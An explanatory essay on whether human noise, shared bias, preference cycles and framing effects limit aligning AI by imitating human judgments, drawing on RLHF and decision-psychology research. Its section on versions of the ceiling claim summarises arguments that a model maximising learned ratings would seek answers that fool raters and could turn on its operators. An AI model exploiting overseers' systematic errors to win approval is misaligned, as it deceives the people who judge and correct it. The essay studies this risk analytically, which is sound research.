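# Human inconsistency as a limit on aligning AI by imitation

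## What it means to align an AI by copying human judgment

AI alignment is the problem of making AI systems reliably do what people want. Nobody has managed to write down what people want as a set of rules, so most practical methods work from examples. Developers collect human judgments about particular cases, train a model to reproduce, predict or build on them, and hope that it generalizes to new cases. This is imitation-based alignment in a broad sense. It includes the usual methods for turning a raw language model into an assistant, and several proposals for supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors.

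Human judgments can be inconsistent. The same person may answer the same question differently on two days, or change their answer when the wording changes but the facts don't. Some people's choices are circular, so that they choose A over B, B over C, and C over A. This raises the question of whether inconsistency limits how well an AI can be aligned by copying human judgment, even with more data and computing, unless the judgments themselves improve.

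*AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (Irving and Askell, 2019) made this a research problem. It described a scheme in which developers ask people many questions about what they want, fit a model to the answers, and optimise an AI against that model. If people answered reliably and accurately, the only uncertainty left would be in the machine learning. But people know too little, reason too briefly and have biases, and different ways of asking bring out different biases. Irving and Askell concluded that part of alignment is experimental psychology. They called for social scientists to run experiments in which people play both the human and the AI, because the AI systems of 2019 could not yet fill the AI role. *Cognitive Science*, a current research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute, builds on their list of questions and covers how to design training so that raters' limited attention,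 reasoning flaws and "moral blind spots" do the least damage.

### How human judgment gets into a model

The most direct way to copy human judgment is to copy demonstrations. People write good answers, or carry out a task while software records them, and training adjusts the model until it gives high probability to what they did. Their judgment shows only in what they chose to write or do, because they never score anything.

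Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses comparisons because comparing two answers is usually easier than writing one. People see two answers to the same request and pick the better one. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict those picks by giving every answer a score. It commonly uses the Bradley-Terry model, a formula in which a wider gap between two scores means people are more likely to pick the higher-scoring answer. Developers then train the language model to produce answers that score highly. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) points out that this method assumes that each person has a preference about the answers, that the comparison task captures it, and that pooling people's picks recovers the true signal when they disagree.

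A third possibility is to improve the human's judgment before copying it. A person with AI assistants, or with a procedure for splitting a hard question into easier ones, can answer questions they could not answer alone. Developers can train a model to give the assisted person's answer directly, a step called distillation. In iterated amplification, the distilled model becomes the assistant for the next round, so each round copies a better-equipped human than the last.

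Collecting human verdicts is slow and expensive, so developers also train an AI judge on them to grade outputs. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) describes a widespread variant, reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which an "evaluator" model grades the outputs of a "generator" model against a constitution, a set of principles that people wrote. Human judgment still influences the grades, but less directly, through those principles and the human material from which the evaluator learned to apply them.

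These routes differ in what happens to a mistake. A model that copies demonstrations or assisted answers should repeat their mistakes about as often as they occur in the originals. A reward model or an AI judge instead scores answers, and training moves the language model towards whatever scores well. That includes answers no person ever wrote, some of which score well only because the scorer is wrong about them. Optimisation pressure is how strongly training pushes the model towards high scores. Under enough of it, a mistake can become an enlarged error, meaning one that is more frequent in the trained AI than it was in the human data.

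### Noise and shared error

Whether copying human judgment reproduces a defect in it depends first on whether the defect has a consistent direction. Noise is unwanted variation among judgments of the same case, with no consistent direction. Some of it comes from differences between people, and some, called occasion noise, comes from one person judging the same case differently at different times. A shared error, also called bias or systematic error, is a mistake made in the same direction by many people, or by one person on many occasions.

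In *Noise and the Two Kinds of Error*, Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein use a shooting range to distinguish bias from noise. A biased team's shots land close together but off the bull's-eye, so an onlooker could predict roughly where the next one will land. That isn't possible with a noisy team, whose shots scatter evenly around the target. This is the difference that matters for machine learning, because a learning algorithm finds whatever makes the next data point predictable, and so can learn the biased team's error as easily as anything else about them.

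The two kinds of error add up in a simple way. In Nesterak's *A Conversation with Daniel Kahneman About ‘Noise’*, the psychologist gives the equation, which he calls trivial and extremely important:

mean squared error = bias² + noise²

Bias here is the average error, and noise is the standard deviation of the errors, so noise² is their variance. Suppose an answer deserves 50 marks and a rater who grades it four times gives 52, 56, 52 and 56. The errors are 2, 6, 2 and 6, and their squares average 20. Of that 20, 16 is the square of the bias, which is 4, and the remaining 4 is the variance. Averaging the four marks gives 54, which removes the variance but leaves the squared error of 16 due to bias.

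The equation treats a point of noise and a point of bias as equally harmful, but noise is much easier to detect. Kahneman describes a "noise audit", in which an organisation gives the same realistic case to several employees who do the same job and looks at the spread of their answers. At one insurance company, executives expected underwriters to differ by about 10 percent, but the actual figure was closer to 55 percent. An organisation can run this audit without knowing the correct answer, which it would need to measure bias. People often don't know the correct answer to the questions where they most want help from a capable AI.

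The equation also assumes that a correct answer exists. UK AISI's agenda openly assumes that the quality of an output is knowable in principle, even if no rater can see it now. For questions of value, Irving and Askell suggest defining the correct answer as the one a person would give after learning of their own biases, with all the world's knowledge available and unlimited time to think. Philosophers call this reflective equilibrium. Bias is then the difference between the answers raters give now and those they would give under these conditions.

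### How much averaging can remove

If noise were the only problem, the solution would be to collect more judgments. How well this works depends on whether the judges' errors are independent.

Take n judges who are right on average, each with errors of standard deviation s, and let the errors of any two judges correlate at ρ (rho). A correlation of 0 means that one judge's error carries no information about another's; at 1 they all make the same error every time. The variance of the average is the sum of n individual variances, s² each, and n(n − 1) covariances, ρs² each, divided by n². That simplifies to:

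variance of the average = s²(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

The second term inside the bracket shrinks as the number of judges, n, grows, while the first does not depend on n. It is as if each judge's error had a private part with variance (1 − ρ)s² and a part shared by all judges with variance ρs², and averaging reduced only the private part.

If each judge's errors have a standard deviation of s = 10 marks, averaging 100 independent judges reduces it to 1. If the judges' errors correlate at 0.3, averaging 100 of them reduces it only to about 5.5. At that correlation, ten judges would give 6.1, and a million would still give about 5.5.

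The error that judges share can change direction from case to case. For example, they may all overrate long answers and underrate blunt ones, so that their errors cancel over the whole set of cases even though they err together on each one. Any constant bias b adds a further b² to the mean squared error, however many judges there are. Likewise, if one person judges a case on a hundred different days, averaging those judgments reduces the occasion noise but not the effect of that person's habits.

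Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, calculated how many independent sources would be as informative as a group of dependent ones, and found that the upper bounds on this number "tend to be remarkably low". For n sources with correlation ρ, the number is n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ), which can never exceed 1/ρ. The hundred judges above are as informative as 3.3 independent ones.

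It is harder to say how large ρ is among real experts. Broomell and Budescu, in *Why Are Experts Correlated?*, collect correlations of 0.60 among managers forecasting a magazine's advertising pages, 0.76 to 0.79 in medicine and 0.84 to 0.97 in sports forecasting. They attribute this agreement to shared information and similar training. But these are correlations between judgments, and good judges agree partly because they are all tracking the truth. The correlation between their errors may be much lower, so these figures can't be used directly as ρ in the formula.

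*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) directly measures how correlated AI judges' errors are. It reports an average correlation of 0.39 across a panel of nine, which makes the panel worth 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 of about 1,000 items, when fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. *RoPoLL* (2026) concludes that, at correlations between 0.3 and 0.5, adding judges beyond the second or third gains almost nothing.

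Training a model on many people's labels averages them. A model that minimises squared error over many similar cases learns to predict the mean label. Most of the differences between individual labellers cancel out in that mean, but everything they have in common remains.

### Three versions of the ceiling claim

People who say that human inconsistency or error limits imitation mean different things by it, and evidence against one version of the claim may not count against another.

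*Welcome to the Era of Experience* (Silver and Sutton, 2025) argues that imitating humans "likely cannot achieve superhuman intelligence across many important topics and tasks", since new theorems and inventions are by definition missing from the data. Silver and Sutton see a similar limit in human ratings. When an expert judges an action before anyone has seen its consequences, the AI cannot discover strategies that the expert undervalues, and this usually results in an "impenetrable ceiling". For example, an AI trained on the human reasoning of 5,000 years ago might have explained physical events by spirits, and getting past that required experiments rather than more reasoning of the same kind. Silver and Sutton therefore propose rewards measured in the world, such as a patient's resting heart rate or a student's exam results. They are writing mainly about capability. Applied to alignment,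 the claim would be that an AI trained on ratings never serves people's aims better than the raters can recognise.

A more limited version of the claim is that an AI copying human judgment can improve on it by averaging out the noise, but will keep the errors people share. This applies the averaging formula to training. The UK AI Security Institute's *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (2025) considers a procedure that can question a human. Repeating a question can cancel out random errors but not systematic ones, so where the human is systematically wrong, the procedure has to reach its conclusion through different questions. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) applies the worry to AI systems that do alignment research, much of which is hard for people to check. It argues that human approval of such hard-to-check work does not show that a result is correct,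 and that systematic mistakes can pass unnoticed into the decision to deploy a model.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, stated this version most starkly in *AGI Ruin* (2022). He wrote that human raters make "regular, compactly describable, predictable errors". The model that best predicts their ratings must therefore predict the errors too, and so give higher scores to the cases that fool people. An AI that learns the ratings perfectly and then maximises them will search for those cases. Yudkowsky concludes that a sufficiently powerful AI of this kind would kill its operators. The argument concerns perfect learning and maximisation, and much of the disagreement is over how close real training comes to either.

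Irving and Askell were less certain of the outcome. They expected debate, in which two AI systems argue before a human judge, to work for judges above some threshold of ability and to make errors worse for judges below it. They note that voting has a similar threshold. By Condorcet's jury theorem, a majority of independent judges is very likely right if each judge is slightly better than chance, and very likely wrong if each is slightly worse.

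In the remaining, more fundamental version, there is no consistent judgment to copy. Ghafouri and colleagues sort raters' responses along a scale. At one end are genuine preferences, which stay the same over time and across equivalent wordings. In the middle are preferences that a person forms on the spot from whatever seems relevant at that moment. At the other end are "non-attitudes", answers from people who have no opinion and reply only because they were asked. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that many comparisons between a clearly good answer and a clearly bad one reflect stable preferences, but they have doubts about value-laden questions such as harm or political neutrality, on which alignment increasingly relies.

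Human judgment is also hard to copy because experts disagree with each other. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), experts rated how well an AI's mental-health answers kept to proper boundaries. Their agreement score was 0.087, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. Averaging such ratings produces a label that matches no expert's view.

Irving and Askell had already quoted the economist Robert Sugden's warning against picturing a person as a perfectly rational agent inside an error-prone psychological shell. If there is no such inner agent, raters have no settled answer to some questions, even at reflective equilibrium. Those questions have no true value from which to measure bias, so we cannot use the error equation to judge whether one copy of human judgment is better than another.

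## Choice experiments on intransitive preferences

If a person chooses A over B, B over C, and C over A, no set of scores can represent these preferences, because A would have to score higher than itself. A reward model gives each answer one score, so it cannot reproduce a cycle however many comparisons it is trained on.

Philosophers and economists have an older reason to worry about cycles, called the money pump. Suppose a person with this cycle owns C and will pay a penny to swap it for something they prefer. A trader offers B in exchange for C and a penny, then A for B and a penny, then C for A and a penny. The person is back to owning C, three cents poorer, and would accept the first offer again. Most people would probably notice before long, but an AI that copied the cycle exactly and acted on it would be open to the same trades.

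Real preference cycles would be the clearest case of people having no consistent judgment for an AI to copy. Psychologists and economists have argued for more than fifty years about whether people have such cycles or only make mistakes and change their minds.

### Tversky's five gambles

Most of the evidence comes from choices between small gambles, and most of the argument goes back to the psychologist Amos Tversky's *Intransitivity of Preferences* (1969). Tversky used five gambles, whose prizes Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober convert to 2007 dollars in *Transitivity of Preferences* (2011). The first gives a 7 in 24 chance of $28.00 and the last an 11 in 24 chance of $22.40. The other three are evenly spaced between them, so a bigger prize always comes with a smaller chance of winning.

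Each participant saw each of the ten possible pairs of the five gambles 20 times, with other gambles in between to make earlier answers harder to remember. Participants had to pick one gamble each time and could not say they were indifferent. Tversky counted one gamble as preferred to another if the participant chose it in most of the 20 trials.

By this measure some participants' preferences were circular, and Tversky concluded that people can be systematically intransitive. He proposed that they were following a rule called a lexicographic semiorder, in which a person picks the bigger prize when two chances of winning look about the same and the better chance when they clearly differ. The chances in neighbouring gambles differ by only 1 in 24, which is hard to see on the wheels that displayed the odds, so someone following the rule would move step by step from the $22.40 gamble up to the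 $28.00 one. Offered those two gambles together, they would see that the $28.00 gamble has a much worse chance and go back to the $22.40 one.

Tversky's experiment could not show how common cycles are, because he had screened 18 volunteers and kept the eight who seemed prone to them. When Iverson and Falmagne reanalysed the data in 1985, they found that only one of the apparent violations of transitivity was statistically significant. The reanalysis received little attention. Regenwetter and colleagues found more than 600 citations of Tversky's paper over 20 years and fewer than 25 of the reanalysis.

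### Two ways to test for a cycle

Researchers call Tversky's criterion weak stochastic transitivity. Write P(x,y) for the probability that a person offered x and y chooses x. The criterion is:

if P(x,y) ≥ ½ and P(y,z) ≥ ½, then P(x,z) ≥ ½

This criterion makes sense for a person who has one fixed ranking and makes mistakes less than half the time on each pair, because their majority choices then follow the ranking. *Is Complexity the Problem?* (2026), an economics paper on random choice, still uses the criterion and equates it with the transitivity of the preference relation.

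A person may not have one fixed ranking. Regenwetter and colleagues imagine a student, Jim, who regularly offers his advisor a choice of two meeting places. Out of 30 choices between each pair, she picks the alumni center (A) over the business library (B) 20 times, the library over the coffee shop (C) 20 times, and the coffee shop over the alumni center 20 times. She always picks the place nearer to where she has just taught, so her ranking depends on the day. On Mondays she teaches next to A, and her ranking is A, B, C. On Wednesdays it is B, C, A, and on Fridays it is C, A, B. Her ranking is consistent each day, and her choices form a cycle only when Jim adds the days together.

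The same thing happens with groups. If three raters each hold one of those three rankings, different majorities pick A over B, B over C, and C over A, which is Condorcet's voting paradox. So a cycle in comparisons pooled from many raters is no evidence that any one of them has cyclic preferences.

Regenwetter and colleagues propose a different test, the triangle inequality:

P(x,y) + P(y,z) − P(x,z) ≤ 1

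The inequality follows if a person always has some consistent ranking, though perhaps a different one each time. If they prefer x to y on a share P(x,y) of occasions and y to z on a share P(y,z), they must hold both preferences on a share of at least P(x,y) + P(y,z) − 1. On those occasions they also prefer x to z, so P(x,z) must be at least that large, which means P(x,y) + P(y,z) − P(x,z) can't exceed 1. Jim's advisor satisfies this, since 2/3 + 2/3 − 1/3 is exactly 1.

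Jim's friend Bob has an advisor who looks much more orderly. The advisor chooses A over B 90 percent of the time, B over C 90 percent of the time, and A over C 70 percent of the time. He still fails the test, because 0.9 + 0.9 − 0.7 is 1.1, which is above the limit of 1. If he had a consistent ranking every day, he would choose A over C at least 80 percent of the time.

Most of the evidence for cycles disappeared under this test. Regenwetter and colleagues reanalyzed data from more than 20 studies of supposedly intransitive choice. Of 107 data sets that pooled participants, 12 fell outside what a mixture of consistent rankings could produce, and only 4 did so significantly, about as many as expected by chance. The choices of six of Tversky's eight participants also fell outside that range, but only one participant's did so significantly.

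They also repeated Tversky's experiment with 18 students they had not screened. They used his gambles, a second set with equal expected values, and a third with prizes such as coffees and film rentals. Of the 54 resulting sets of choices, 52 were compatible with consistent rankings, and the other two came from the same student. Counting cyclic triples would have misled them, because the compatible sets had between 0 and 55, while the two incompatible sets had 29 and 46.

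### Birnbaum's objections and his error model

Michael Birnbaum, a psychologist at California State University, Fullerton, agreed that the evidence for Tversky's cycles was weak but thought the new test was no better than the old one. In *Testing Mixture Models of Transitive Preference* (2011), he objected that both tests treat each pair separately and so ignore which choices a person made together. Someone could answer all three questions in each of 100 rounds, choosing A over B, B over C, and C over A in 66 rounds and the reverse of all three in the other 34. Their answers would form a cycle in every round but still pass the triangle inequality, with percentages almost the same as those of Jim's advisor, who never has a cyclic preference.

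The inequality can also fail for someone whose preferences have no cycles, as Birnbaum showed in *Testing Transitivity of Preference in Individuals* (2021). His example is a person with one fixed ranking who chooses wrongly 10 percent of the time on two of the pairs and 30 percent of the time on the third. That produces choice rates of 90, 90 and 70 percent, the same as those of Bob's advisor, so the advisor may also have a fixed ranking and sometimes make mistakes.

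| What the person is really like | A over B | B over C | A over C | Weak stochastic transitivity | Triangle inequality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three consistent rankings, one per day | 67% | 67% | 33% | fails | passes |
| A cycle every time, in either direction | 66% | 66% | 34% | fails | passes |
| One fixed ranking, with slips | 90% | 90% | 70% | passes | fails |
| A cycle two-thirds of the time | 67% | 67% | 67% | passes | passes |

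The statistical analysis by Regenwetter and colleagues also assumed that each answer is independent of the person's earlier ones. Birnbaum checked this in their data and found that, for 15 of the 18 students, answers agreed less between rounds that were further apart in time. This suggests that the students' preferences drifted over the session, so their answers were not independent.

In Birnbaum's alternative, the true-and-error model, people answer each question twice within a short session. Any change of answer within the session counts as an error, on the assumption that real preferences don't change so quickly. If e is the error rate on a question, a person gives two different answers when they make an error on one occasion but not the other, which has probability 2e(1 − e). Someone who changes their answer 18 percent of the time therefore has an error rate of 10 percent.

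With three pairs, each asked twice, there are 64 possible combinations of answers. Birnbaum fits the model to how often each combination occurs, estimating an error rate for each pair and how often the person truly holds each of the eight possible patterns of preference. Two of those patterns are cycles. If setting their frequencies to zero makes the model fit significantly worse, the person truly holds cyclic preferences.

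By the model's estimates, hardly anyone has truly intransitive preferences among gambles like Tversky's. Birnbaum reports an estimate of about 1 percent of people for one set of three gambles, based on a study in which 327 people chose between versions of Tversky's gambles with prizes 100 times larger. *Risky decision making* tested gambles in which people often miss that one option is plainly better. Their preferences might form cycles if they notice this only in the simpler comparisons, but the study found very few people, if any, with real cycles.

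Other gambles produce more intransitive choices. Butler and Pogrebna (2018), in *Predictably intransitive preferences*, designed sets of three gambles so that people who choose whichever of two gambles is more likely to pay more would choose intransitively. In one set, each gamble has three equally likely prizes: 15, 15 and 3 pounds for X, 10, 10 and 10 pounds for Y, and 27, 5 and 5 pounds for Z. X pays more than Y with probability 2/3, Y pays more than Z with probability 2/3, and Z pays more than X with probability 5/9, so anyone following the rule would choose X over Y, Y over Z, and Z over X.

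Butler and Pogrebna reported that cycles could be the most common pattern of preference. Birnbaum applied his error model to their data and estimated that about 11 percent of preference patterns were cycles in the predicted direction and 18 percent were cycles in the opposite direction. So some cycles were real, but the rule that inspired the gambles explained only a minority of them.

Birnbaum then gave gambles of this design to 22 people, who answered each question 60 times over 30 sessions. Most people's choices were consistent with transitivity, but 7 people showed significant evidence of real cycles at least part of the time. 14 showed evidence that their true preferences changed between sessions.

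### Using response times to separate noise from cycles

Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Garagnani (2024), in *Identifying Nontransitive Preferences*, try to separate errors from preferences by measuring how long people take to choose. Psychologists have long found that people make more errors and choose more slowly when they value two options almost equally. If errors cause an apparent cycle, at least one of the choices in it should therefore be slow, so a cycle in which every choice was fast is harder to attribute to error.

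They turn this idea into an exact condition. Count how often a person has chosen x over y in t seconds or less, and how often they have chosen y over x in t seconds or less. If x is never behind, whatever t is, then the person prefers x, or at least doesn't prefer y. With F(x,y)(t) for the share of x choices made within t seconds, the condition is:

P(x,y) × F(x,y)(t) ≥ P(y,x) × F(y,x)(t) for every t

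Alós-Ferrer and colleagues prove that this holds for any noise that averages to zero, provided that stronger preferences lead to faster choices. They count a cycle as genuine only if every pair in it meets the condition.

The example of Jim's advisor shows why response times help. She chose A over B on two days out of three, but on both days the two places were next to each other in her ranking. On Wednesdays B was the nearest place and A the furthest, so choosing B over A was easy and presumably quick. B is therefore ahead among her fastest choices, and the method does not conclude that she prefers A to B. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues work through a numerical example of the same form.

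They applied the method to two existing datasets from experiments on transitivity. In the first, by Davis-Stober and colleagues, 60 people each made 960 choices between lotteries. In the second, by Kalenscher and colleagues, 30 people in a brain scanner chose among five lotteries and saw each pair 20 times.

| | Davis-Stober and colleagues' data | Kalenscher and colleagues' data |
|---|---|---|
| Potential cycles that violated weak stochastic transitivity | 20.56% | 15.42% |
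| Violations in which every choice was fast for that person | 54.38% | 90.25% |
| Violations that the full method confirmed as genuine | 19.24% | 39.58% |

Multiplying the first and last rows suggests that roughly 4 percent of the potential cycles in the first dataset and 6 percent in the second were confirmed. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues treat their figures as lower bounds because the method doesn't establish whether the remaining violations were noise.

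One participant in the scanner study chose a 41 percent chance of $400 over a 38 percent chance of $425 in 65 percent of trials, and the 38 percent chance of $425 over a 35 percent chance of $450 in 90 percent of trials. But they also chose the 35 percent chance of $450 over the 41 percent chance of $400 in 60 percent of trials. All three preferences met the condition. This is the reverse of the pattern Tversky described, because the person gave up a little money for a slightly better chance at each step and then went back to the bigger prize. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues found that the most frequent cycles were chains of small trade-offs like these, which people reversed when they compared the first and last gambles directly. If they are right, Tversky's conclusion still holds, but his explanation does not cover the typical case.

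Some of the confirmed cycles may be due to luck, because the proof concerns a person's true choice probabilities and the experiments only estimate them. The 60 percent in this example is about 12 choices out of 20, and someone choosing by coin flip would reach at least 12 about a quarter of the time. The method would also count a fast, confident mistake as a preference. Birnbaum suspects that Tversky's cycles, if they were real, came from people seeing two slightly different wheels as identical. Someone who did that would choose quickly and consistently, so the cycle would look genuine.

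In January 2026, EconPapers' *Details about Carlos Alós-Ferrer* still listed the study only as a working paper. Neither Birnbaum nor Regenwetter seems to have published a reply.

### How common real cycles are

Birnbaum counts people and Alós-Ferrer and colleagues count potential cycles, so these studies don't give a single rate. The rate also depends heavily on the gambles. Denying real cycles altogether would be too strong, but they are a minority pattern even in experiments designed to produce them.

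 Changing preferences were more common in Birnbaum's study of individuals, and ordinary slips turn up in every dataset.

The difference determines whether collecting more answers can fix the problem. If a person has one ranking and sometimes makes mistakes, asking again and taking the majority answer recovers the ranking. If their preferences change, as those of Jim's advisor do, the majority answers can form a cycle that the person never held at any one moment. If the person's preferences really are cyclic, more answers only make the cycle clearer.

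It is hard to say how far these results carry over to judgments about morality or the quality of an AI's answers. The gambles involved weighing one number against another, and researchers chose them so that neither option was obviously better. Many comparisons between AI answers are easier because one answer is plainly worse on every count, but others are harder because a rater may have to weigh accuracy against tone, length and caution. If cycles come from trading off features in small steps, those harder comparisons could produce them too, but we can't infer how often from the rates in lottery experiments. Ordinary rating data wouldn't be enough to estimate this either, unless the same rater judges all three pairs among three answers more than once.

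What a cycle shows depends on the question. When three answers differ in factual accuracy, there is a correct order, so a rater with a cycle must be wrong about at least one pair. Choices between gambles have no such correct order, and moral questions may not either. *Rational Intransitive Preferences* (2022), a philosophical article, argues that rationality requires transitivity only in some cases. On that view, some cycles are not mistakes, and an AI that replaced them with a single ranking would misrepresent what the person values. Lottery experiments can't settle this, because they record what people choose, not whether they would stand by a cycle after seeing it.

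## Experiments on framing and question order

Preference cycles are rare, and finding one takes many repeated choices. Psychologists can produce a different kind of inconsistency much more easily by describing the same choice in two ways. A framing effect occurs when people's answers change with the wording even though the facts are the same. The order of the questions can also change answers.

### The disease problem

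Tversky and Kahneman (1981), in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, asked students to imagine that the United States was preparing for an unusual disease that would probably kill 600 people. The students chose between two programs for fighting it. One group read descriptions of the programs in terms of lives saved, and a second group read descriptions in terms of deaths.

| Version | Sure program | Gamble | Chose the sure program | Chose the gamble |
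|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Saved" (152 people) | 200 people will be saved | 1/3 chance that all 600 are saved, 2/3 chance that nobody is | 72% | 28% |
| "Die" (155 people) | 400 people will die | 1/3 chance that nobody dies, 2/3 chance that all 600 do | 22% | 78% |

Saving 200 people out of 600 means 400 die, so the two sure programs are identical, and so are the two gambles. But most people chose the sure program in the first version and the gamble in the second.

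Tversky and Kahneman explain this with prospect theory, in which people judge outcomes as gains or losses, and each further life gained or lost counts for a little less than the one before. Saving 600 people then feels less than three times as good as saving 200, so a one-in-three chance of saving 600 looks worse than saving 200 for certain. Likewise, 600 deaths feel less than one and a half times as bad as 400, so a two-in-three chance of 600 deaths looks better than 400 deaths for certain.

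Klein, Ratliff and colleagues, in *Investigating Variation in Replicability*, repeated the experiment with 6,271 people in 36 samples, 11 of them from outside the United States. The effect was about half its original size, with a Cohen's d of 0.60 against 1.13. Cohen's d measures the gap between two groups in standard deviations (0.2 counts as small, 0.5 as medium and 0.8 as large). The effect was statistically significant in 86 percent of the samples and was not significantly reversed in any. It varied between samples no more than chance would predict.

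The same project tested question order. People were more willing to admit North Korean reporters to their own country if they had just said whether North Korea should admit theirs. This effect was smaller, at 0.30, but again no sample showed a significant effect in the opposite direction. Changing the verb in a question had a far larger effect, at 1.96. Many people who would not "allow" speeches against democracy would not "forbid" them either.

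Other large studies of the disease problem have found effects close to 0.60. *A Systematic Review of Risky-Choice Framing Effects* (Kühberger, 2023) cites a survey of over 100,000 people in 49 countries that found an effect of about that size. It also cites an experiment that varied the topic, numbers, probabilities and layout, in which the frame still shifted choices by about 26 percentage points on average. Framing matters less in health messages, where stressing the benefits of acting has much the same effect as stressing the costs of not acting.

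*Valence framing effects on moral judgments* (McDonald, Graves and colleagues, 2021) pooled 146 experiments with 49,564 participants. The average effect was 0.50 when different people saw each frame, but many results were suspiciously close to the threshold of statistical significance, and small studies with weak effects seemed to be missing. Correcting for this reduced the estimate to 0.22. That is probably too low for the disease problem, because Klein and colleagues counted every laboratory's result and still found 0.60. The average is harder to interpret for moral judgment in general, because about 85 percent of the effect sizes came from the disease problem or a variant of it.

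### Choosing one bet and pricing the other higher

People's preferences can also reverse when they give their answer in a different way. In three experiments reported in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971) had 261 male students choose between pairs of bets and later name a price for each bet separately. One bet in each pair offered a better chance of winning and the other a bigger prize. Students who chose the bet with the better chance often put a higher price on the other one.

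Lichtenstein and Slovic interviewed one student about two bets. Bet A gave him an 11 in 36 chance of winning 1,600 points, and otherwise he lost 150. Bet B gave him a 35 in 36 chance of winning 400 points, and otherwise he lost 100. On average the bets are worth almost the same, about 385 and 386 points. They asked him three times, and he chose B each time, but he always put a higher price on A. He priced B at 400 points each time and A at 500, 650 and 550. Random error is an unlikely explanation, because he contradicted himself in the same way each time.

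Taken literally, his answers form a cycle. He values A as much as 550 points, prefers 550 points to 400, values B as much as 400 points, and prefers B to A. An experimenter who asked only for choices would miss this cycle, because finding it requires both his choices and his valuations.

Lichtenstein and Slovic suggest that people who name a price start from the prize and adjust downwards for the bet's other features. A choice has no such starting point, so the size of the prize affects prices more than choices. They add that "one need not call this behavior irrational". In *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*, they found the same reversals among casino patrons in Las Vegas, including for bets that lose money on average.

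Something similar could happen when people judge AI answers. Suppose raters give more weight to length when they score answers one at a time than when they compare two side by side. Two developers using the same raters and the same answers could then train their models in opposite directions if one collected scores and the other collected comparisons.

### Philosophers and physicians

Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, found that the order in which moral philosophers considered dilemmas affected their judgments about as much as it affected those of two comparison groups, even though philosophers think about such cases for a living. The order also affected which general moral principles the philosophers endorsed afterwards. Cushman and Greene (2011), describing the study before it was published, put the number of philosophers at about 280, all with at least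 a master's degree in philosophy.

In *Philosophers’ Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman followed this with a larger experiment on 497 philosophers and 921 other people with graduate degrees. In one dilemma, a runaway boxcar will kill five people unless someone flips a switch that sends it towards one person instead. In another, someone can save the five by pushing a hiker into the boxcar's path. Among participants who judged the switch first, 24 percent rated the two actions as morally equal, compared with 45 percent of those who judged the push first. The order did not affect philosophers significantly less than the others.

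Philosophers did no better than the other participants on versions of the disease problem. When the first problem they saw described deaths, 79 percent of philosophers chose the gamble, compared with 32 percent when it described lives saved. The figures for the other participants were 83 and 43 percent.

Half of the participants had to wait 15 seconds before answering and were told to consider other ways of describing the case. They took roughly twice as long as the rest, but the effects were just as large. Philosophers who knew about framing effects, claimed expertise on them or said they already had a stable opinion were swayed too. Some of these groups were small, so a modest benefit of expertise could have gone undetected. The effect on general principles was less robust. In the larger experiment, the order of the dilemmas did not detectably change whether philosophers endorsed the principle,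 as it had in the earlier experiment.

Horvath and Wiegmann, in *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, are slightly more optimistic. They tested five kinds of framing on moral philosophers and laypeople. The disease-type frame had the largest effect and swayed both groups. In another scenario, a man could divert a shark from five swimmers towards a fisherman. The wording of the question, which mentioned either the five "being saved" or the fisherman "being killed", made a significant difference only to laypeople. Horvath and Wiegmann see this as a real advantage for the philosophers, but they did not correct for testing five scenarios, and the overall difference between the groups was not significant.

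Tversky and Kahneman report that physicians, who make life-and-death choices at work, showed the same reversal as students. *The Psychology of Preferences*, a popular article on this research, describes giving the disease problem to a large number of physicians. Schwitzgebel and Cushman cite a study in which intelligence analysts were more prone to the reversal than college students.

### Showing people one frame or both

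Tversky and Kahneman showed each person only one version of the disease problem. This prevented people from comparing the versions and measured the average effect of the frame, but it cannot identify who would have changed their answer. The share choosing the sure program fell from 72 percent in one version to 22 percent in the other. If the two groups were alike, at least 50 percent of people would have switched from the sure program to the gamble. The figure could be as high as 72 percent if another 22 percent would have switched the other way.

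Results of this kind are easy to misread. McDonald and colleagues criticise an earlier meta-analysis that subtracted one group's share from the other's and concluded that about 80 percent of people's moral intuitions do not change with the frame. The difference between groups gives only the minimum number of changes.

Researchers can see whose answers change by showing each person both versions, but the first answer can influence the second. Schwitzgebel and Cushman gave each participant one problem in each frame, and the answers to the second problem were closer to an even split, as one would expect if some people stuck with their first choice. A changed answer also doesn't prove that the frame caused the change, since people sometimes answer an identical question differently. To separate the effect of the frame from this inconsistency, researchers need to repeat each wording as well, much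 as Birnbaum did with his questions about gambles.

Of the 109 articles that McDonald and colleagues reviewed, only 19 showed the same people both frames. The average effect in those was 0.67, but this can't be compared with the 0.50 from experiments that showed each person one frame. The 0.67 is the effect divided by how much people differ in their reaction to the frame, while the 0.50 is the effect divided by how much they differ in their answers.

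### Whether the answers could be reasonable

A framing effect is a mistake only if the two descriptions mean the same thing to the person reading them. The psychologist David Mandel, whose argument Schwitzgebel and Cushman discuss, suggests that people may read "200 people will be saved" as "at least 200", and "400 people will die" as "at least 400". On that reading, the sure program could save more than 200 people in the first version and leave more than 400 dead in the second, so both majority choices make sense.

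A speaker's choice of words can also carry information. Kühberger describes Sher and McKenzie's theory that speakers tend to mention whatever exceeds their expectations. Someone who says that 200 people will be saved is hinting that this is more than they expected, and a listener can reasonably take that as a recommendation.

Some evidence supports this kind of objection. In the original problem, the sure program's description accounts for only some of the 600 people, while the gamble's accounts for everyone. When researchers completed the sure program's description, for example by adding that 400 people would not be saved, the framing effect disappeared. It also disappeared when they cut part of the gamble's description. These results fit Mandel's reading, but Kühberger points out that emotion could explain them too, because a description that mentions both survivors and victims no longer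 sounds purely good or purely bad.

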